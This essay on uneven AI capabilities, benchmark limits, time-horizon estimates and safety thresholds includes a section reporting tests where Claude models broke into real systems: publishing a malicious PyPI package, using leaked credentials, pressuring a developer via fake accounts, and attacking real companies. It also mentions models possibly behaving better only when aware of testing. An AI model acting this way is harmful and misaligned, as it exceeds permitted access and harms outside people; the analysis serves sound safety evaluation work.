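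Models with equal index scores can have different strengths. Epoch's Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke down the index for the earlier pair of models, GPT-6 Astra (166 overall) and Fable 5.1 (164). GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. An employer can handle this kind of jaggedness by checking the scores for the relevant field. To find unsystematic competence, Epoch would have to vary the combinations of skills within one kind of task.

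Performance on real work is rising quickly from a low base. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges rate a model's work on paid freelance projects as at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score was 2.5% when the index launched and that Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, though better scaffolds account for an unknown part of the rise. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Any estimate of the gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work therefore goes out of date within months.

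### Security tests that reached real systems

In 2026 several models acted against real organisations during tests that were supposed to be harmless. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems, and Anthropic later found a fourth. In each test, the model had to find hidden data on a practice network. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the company that built the tests had left it connected through a configuration error.

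Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It read that someone at the fictional target company regularly installed a software package whose name no one had registered on PyPI, the public library for the Python programming language. After hundreds of attempts to get an email address and a phone number, it published a malicious package under that name, and 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One of them leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to get into the firm's live database.

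An internal research model's practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model tested whether the internet it could reach was real, decided it was a replica, and attacked neighbouring systems, stopping when it recognised a company's name. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less closely.

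Anthropic first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept referring to the internet as simulated. It withdrew that reading in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and attributed the incidents to two tendencies. These were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

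The most useful evidence comes from replays, in which the researchers restarted a model from some point in the record, changed one thing, and watched what it did. They added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the practice network stayed at about 45%. Only a plain statement that the host was on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

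A separate case shows that a model can take unsanctioned actions without a configuration error or a false statement about internet access. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its own security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

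### Item-specific skill, misjudgement or recklessness?

The models' hacking skills carried over from practice networks to the real internet. If any skill failed to carry over, it was judging evidence.

Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the outputs from its tools one at a time, classed 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated about 1% as signs of a real system. This resembles a compositionality gap, since the model could judge individual outputs but not the situation as a whole. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the model often didn't comment either way during the incident.

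Unsystematic competence is still a poor description, because the mistakes were biased towards carrying on with the task and grew more common the longer the model had worked on it. A reminder to stay within the permitted systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in 40% when the model had taken three more turns in between. Random failures would have included stopping too soon as well as carrying on too long. Because the bias has a known direction, evaluators can write tests for it, and Anthropic has now done so.

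Misjudging the situation explains more of the research model's behaviour. The model stopped in every replay when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and in none when the opening described a simulation. When it had explicit permission to give up if the test was broken, it abandoned the task every time, soon after losing its target. But the mistake wasn't entirely innocent, because in replays that started where the model had first recognised the real company's name, it backed off only 5.5% of the time. The good ending in the original run may therefore have been luck.

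Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked far less often when Anthropic added clues that it lacked permission. Recklessness best explains Mythos 5's behaviour, since stronger evidence changed what it wrote about the target but hardly changed what it did. In all three cases, the testers supplied a false belief, and the models' eagerness to finish kept them from correcting it. Anthropic is judging its own models and has already changed its mind once, so the independent investigation it has commissioned from METR matters.

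In tests before release, Anthropic had seen milder versions of both tendencies but nothing to suggest behavior this severe. In a simulated business, for example, Claude Fable 5 found excuses for price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical. But Anthropic had never run a security exercise that both gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted limits. Tests can miss a combination like this no matter how systematic a model's skills are.

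In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the later models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are more aware of being tested. Simulation scores would be the same under either explanation, but behaviour outside a simulation would differ.

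### Why scores and use come apart

Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, attributes much of the gap between models' benchmark scores and their economic impact to what roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. A robot can learn to walk in simulation and then walk on a real floor, because floors are easy to simulate. Hammering a nail is much harder to teach this way, because small errors in simulating the forces between hand and hammer can produce a technique that fails in reality.

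Lee argues that programming and mathematics, like walking, can be simulated well in training. Programming languages have exact rules, and a computer can check a formal proof, so what a model learns in training works outside it. Most office work involves other people, whom no one can simulate well. On this account, high scores go with real ability in some fields but not others because of how the model was trained.

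The account fits the incidents, in which hacking skills learned on practice systems worked on real ones. It fits Epoch's results less well. Setting a token budget too low is a mistake made on a computer, with no customer or colleague involved, and crowding a chart shows poor taste. But both tasks are hard to grade automatically, and developers can't reward an answer in training unless they can grade it. A broader version of the account, in which models improve fastest where developers can both simulate the task and check the result, would fit more of the evidence.

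If Lee is right, failures should cluster in recognisable kinds of work, such as negotiation, and an employer could avoid them by keeping people in charge of that work. Unsystematic competence would leave failures scattered within each kind of work, including programming.

A gap between benchmark scores and performance in deployment can also appear without any weakness peculiar to AI, because work has to meet every requirement, while a test score is an average. A model that independently meets each of ten requirements 65% of the time will produce a fully acceptable result 1.3% of the time. If it meets each one 82% of the time, that rises to 14%. Hong and colleagues offer three further reasons for the gap: benchmarks often compare models with older models instead of with people, they tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

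Observation alone can't separate these explanations, because a real task that a model fails usually differs from the test items in content, length, available tools and standard of success all at once. The incidents became informative only when Anthropic replayed them with one thing changed, which was an experiment rather than observation. Similar replays of ordinary failures at work could show whether a model that fails on a request also fails when the same elements are arranged differently.

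Another weakness of usage records is that users respond to failures. Suppose a model gets half of one kind of request wrong and all other requests right, and that kind makes up a fifth of an office's requests. The model's failure rate is 10%. If the staff learn to do nine in ten of those difficult requests themselves, the rate in the records falls to 1.2%, although the model hasn't changed. A simulation based on those records would carry the low figure over to the next model. It would be accurate until the staff heard that the new model was better and started giving it the difficult requests again.

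## Judging when a dangerous skill has arrived

Developers' safety policies usually depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of skill at which the developer has to add protections or hold back a release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts this practice with older industries, which limit the chance of harm directly. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable. Capability thresholds use a model's skill as a proxy for such figures and usually leave out how likely and how severe the harm would be.

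It also assumes that evaluators can tell when a model has reached the threshold. If a skill is unsystematic, a model may succeed on one case long before it can handle most others, so there is no single date when the skill arrives.

### Three possible dates

Evaluators could say a dangerous skill has arrived when a model first succeeds, when it succeeds reliably on existing test cases, or when it succeeds reliably on new ones. These dates can be far apart. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has each new model attack 40 practice networks ten times each. For each release, the evaluator also builds 20 new networks that combine the same elements differently. It counts an 80% success rate as reliable.

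| Model released | Success on the 40 known networks | Success on new networks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 1 attempt in 400 | 0% |
| September 2027 | 35% | 10% |
| March 2028 | 82% | 40% |
| December 2028 | 95% | 65% |
| June 2029 | 98% | 83% |

The first success comes in March 2027, reliable success on known networks a year later, and reliable success on new ones 15 months after that. If the skill were fully systematic and the known networks had not leaked into training data, the last two dates would be the same.

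The first date depends heavily on effort. At a success rate of one in 400, a team that made only 40 attempts would have about a 10% chance of seeing a success, so it would probably date the skill to September. A better prompt or a larger budget might have moved the date earlier.

The date that matters depends on the danger. Attackers who can keep trying and can see when an attack has worked may need little more than the first success. The third date is more relevant for a model acting alone in systems that nobody has tested it on. A policy that refers only to what a model "can" do doesn't specify which date to use.

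The dates can also fall close together. A model first completed AISI's simulated company attack in April 2026, and about eight months later two OpenAI models were succeeding consistently on the harder Zero Energy network. One new network is a small sample of new cases, but the gap between the first success and the last date is much shorter here than in the invented timeline.

### How evaluators estimate a time horizon

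To set a threshold at reliable success, evaluators need a scale of difficulty. The best-known is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task, and the model is usually much faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a March 2026 research note, METR (2026) gives the formula as

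P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

For example, a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, using base-2 logarithms, should succeed on 86% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only 24 minutes.

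The curve gives an average success rate for each task length, and very different patterns of success can produce the same average. METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks, only about 3% of them would have given the same result six times in a row (2 × 0.5^6). A model with a two-hour horizon could therefore easily complete a particular dangerous two-hour task every time, rather than half the time.

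The same pattern appears across many models. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). If a model's chance of success depended only on how long a task takes humans, and repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

Some of the excess must come from differences in difficulty that length doesn't capture, and those differences could be entirely systematic. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model therefore gives each task its own difficulty. It also includes a term for how a particular AI model does on a particular task, because ability and difficulty don't fully describe the results. That term would capture unsystematic competence, but also an AI model's special strength in one kind of task.

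### Does length put tasks in the right order?

The time humans take to complete METR's software tasks predicts well overall how difficult the tasks are for models. But Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon rises from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both increases are tenfold. They warn that the relationship could also be unusually flat or steep for tasks longer than those in the current set. If it were flat between a day and a month, a small improvement could take a model past a threshold that had looked far away.

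Task length is a much weaker guide to success in ordinary office work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers judge the output of 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. When the success rate started at 60%, a tenfold increase in task length lowered it by only about 6.6 percentage points. In roughly half of the job families, length had no statistically significant link with success.

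A time horizon means little when the curve is this flat, because a small gain in success produces a dramatic jump in the horizon. In the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted, each tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27. If a new model raised success at a given length from 60% to 65%, workers would see five more acceptable answers in every hundred. The model's log-odds would rise by 0.21, and its horizon would grow by a factor of 10^(0.21/0.27), or about six.

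Models also struggle with many tasks that people find easy. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tested five models on using computer software, reports that 76.3% of the tasks predicted to be hard for people were hard for the models, but so were 44.4% of those predicted to be easy. This is probably because models have trouble with perception and interaction, which take people little time. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) puts time horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) could not estimate a horizon for video understanding because a video's length was too weakly linked to the difficulty of questions about it.

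None of this undermines the broad trend in software, where horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude, but it is hard to tell whether a particular model has reached a particular threshold. METR's January note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. That result could not show whether the model had reached a policy threshold of, say, eight hours. Long tasks are also scarce. The critique *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving.

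Testing for higher reliability requires far more data. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. A less varied set might leave out the kind of task that the model can't do. Faulty tasks would also have to make up much less than 1% of the set, since even a fully capable model would fail them.

Some thresholds concern work that can't be graded automatically. In November 2026, METR published new results on skills relevant to AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these skills as also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. For example, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's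 staff found none of the designs useful. A model could therefore have a very long time horizon on programming tasks and still be unable to choose what to investigate next, so a threshold for automated AI research would need to cover both abilities.

### A cyber trend that went out of date twice

AISI applies the same method to hacking, using a success rate of 80%. In November 2025, AISI estimated the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

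Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which would have to double 4.9 times to reach eight hours. Starting from that model, the first estimate would put an eight-hour horizon near the end of 2028, and the second in about August 2027. By the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

Those six tasks don't prove that the horizon had reached eight hours. Even if they were a random sample of tasks that long, solving all six would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 61%. AISI also limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable, but the resulting horizon understates what they can do, so a threshold based on it would trigger late.

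The February trend had looked stable. With any single model left out, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's results for software implied a similar 4.2 months. Such checks show that a trend doesn't depend on one past result, but not that the next model will follow it. AISI says its evidence doesn't establish when AI will reach any particular threshold.

### The jaggedness index as a warning sign

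Morris and colleagues propose watching a model's whole profile of skills instead of one skill at a time. For each task i, they compare the model's score x with the human average μ, in units of the human standard deviation σ:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i.

They cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped values across all N tasks:

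J = √[(1/N) × Σ(z_i − z̄)²],

where z̄ is their average. If a model is equally far above or below people on every task, J is zero.

Their worked example has two tasks: a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

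With two tasks, J is half the distance between their z values. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles, its weaker task, than on mathematics. Morris and colleagues present this only as an illustration of the method.

They argue that developers should track the floor of a model's general ability as well as its dangerous peaks. They think a higher floor makes dangerous peaks more likely to emerge, because specialised skills have more to build on. A rising and smoother floor may also mean that a model is acquiring the mix of reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge that a complex attack requires. On this reading, the drop in jaggedness between the two Gemini models would be a warning, even though it sounds reassuring.

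The same paper raises the opposite possibility, that a very jagged model may be a specialist that can't carry out a complex plan across several fields unless people supply the skills it lacks. That would make it less likely than a smoother model to escape human control. Jaggedness gives much less protection against misuse, since a criminal who has the missing skills can supply them. The paper also warns that great skill in a narrow field, combined with little awareness of context, could cause accidents.

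Both arguments are plausible, but Morris and colleagues leave testing them to future research. The strong general factor in benchmark scores fits the idea that a higher floor and higher peaks go together. However, that factor comes from ordinary skills and doesn't show which rises first. Morris and colleagues also say that tracking the floor alone is not enough, since a sudden peak could still surprise people.

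The index also has limits. If a model improves equally on every task, J doesn't change, so readers need the average as well as J. The cap hides further growth in any skill already three standard deviations above the human average, and a dangerous skill might be in that range. Because each z comes from an average score, the index can't detect uneven performance within a task.

### How developers decide without proof

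The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower limit on the worst a model could do. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies and government institutes, helped write the Consensus. It reports that several developers have been unable to rule out harmful capabilities in biology, chemistry or hacking, and that some now class their models as high-risk and have added safeguards.

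This reverses the burden of proof. The developer has to notice when its evidence that the skill is absent has become too weak, but doesn't have to determine when the skill arrived. Taken literally, the rule would cover every model, since no test can rule out every prompt and combination. It is useful only if developers also say what evidence would be good enough, and the usual tests give them little help with this. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks defined in advance. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity.

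A developer can also act on what it expects. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research that applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. Newsroom America notes that a heavily redacted METR study published earlier that month had suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company.

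A company that acts on a forecast doesn't have to wait for a first success, which testers might miss. But outsiders can't check a forecast by running a test, and a company could also use forecasts to claim that a threshold is still far away. Both of AISI's estimates of the cyber trend turned out too slow, which favours acting early, though this is only one trend in one field.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) in response to the two OpenAI models solving Zero Energy. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advises organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. Nobody had shown that the models could break into a well-defended company, but these precautions are worthwhile even if the models can't.

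### Would tests catch a sudden step?

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biology, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests for such thresholds would detect a sudden jump in capability before it happened.

Arithmetic gives some support to that doubt. Suppose an operation has ten steps, and a model succeeds 95% of the time on nine of them but only 1% of the time on the tenth. It completes the whole operation 0.6% of the time. If a new version raises the tenth step to 95%, the completion rate jumps to 60%, while the average score across the steps rises only from 86% to 95%. An evaluator who tracked only the average would have seen steady progress and no reason for alarm. Tracking each step would have shown that the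 tenth was the only remaining obstacle, but not when a model would overcome it.

Mertens and colleagues found more gradual improvement. Between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models' success on 90-minute office tasks rose from about 60% to 70%, and they improved by similar amounts on shorter and longer tasks. If dangerous skills improved in the same way, evaluators would have years of warning, but the hacking results of 2026 came much faster. The office tasks were also text-based, workers judged them one answer at a time, and many had no single step that could block the rest.

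### False alarms and misses

In a false alarm, the developer adds protections against a skill the model doesn't have, which may delay a useful product, waste money and deny help to legitimate researchers. In a miss, the developer releases a dangerous model without those protections.

A simple rule shows how the two costs set the level of doubt at which to act. Let p be the probability that the model has the skill, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the harm from a miss that protections would have prevented. Protections are worth having when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

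p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 50 times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should act once p exceeds about 2%.

Patchy skill can change the developer's decision even when the test result is the same. Suppose the developer thinks a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous skill, and the model then fails the test. If the skill would be systematic and the test would detect it 95% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.6%, and the developer can release the model without extra protections. If the skill might work on only a few combinations, such as the 20 out of 19,600 in the earlier example, the test could have a 60% chance of missing it. The probability then falls only to about 6%, which is three times the level at which the developer should act.

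This rule's weakness is that nobody knows M or the starting probability. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with this much uncertainty and with harms that are hard to quantify. They mention an alternative from climate planning, in which planners test each option against many possible futures and look for an option that does tolerably well in most of them. Cheap, reversible precautions, such as releasing a model first to a small group, would often do well by that standard.

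The Singapore Consensus calls the same trade-off the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues accept that early protections may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but warn that waiting for clear evidence leads people to neglect some risks systematically. Protections are also imperfect, which lowers M. In one competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products.

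Repeated false alarms could also make developers less willing to respect their own thresholds. The Consensus notes that some companies have revised their safety policies after models crossed earlier thresholds. New evidence can justify such revisions, but companies may also make them under commercial pressure. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related danger in judging a model by how much risk it adds compared with its predecessor or a rival. If each release increased the risk by 10%, every increase might seem acceptable, but after ten releases the risk would be about 2.6 times as high.

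Missing a dangerous skill does the most harm when the developer can't correct the mistake. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw access after discovering a dangerous skill. Once it has published the model's parameters, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. The same test result can therefore justify releasing a model through a monitored service but not publishing its parameters.
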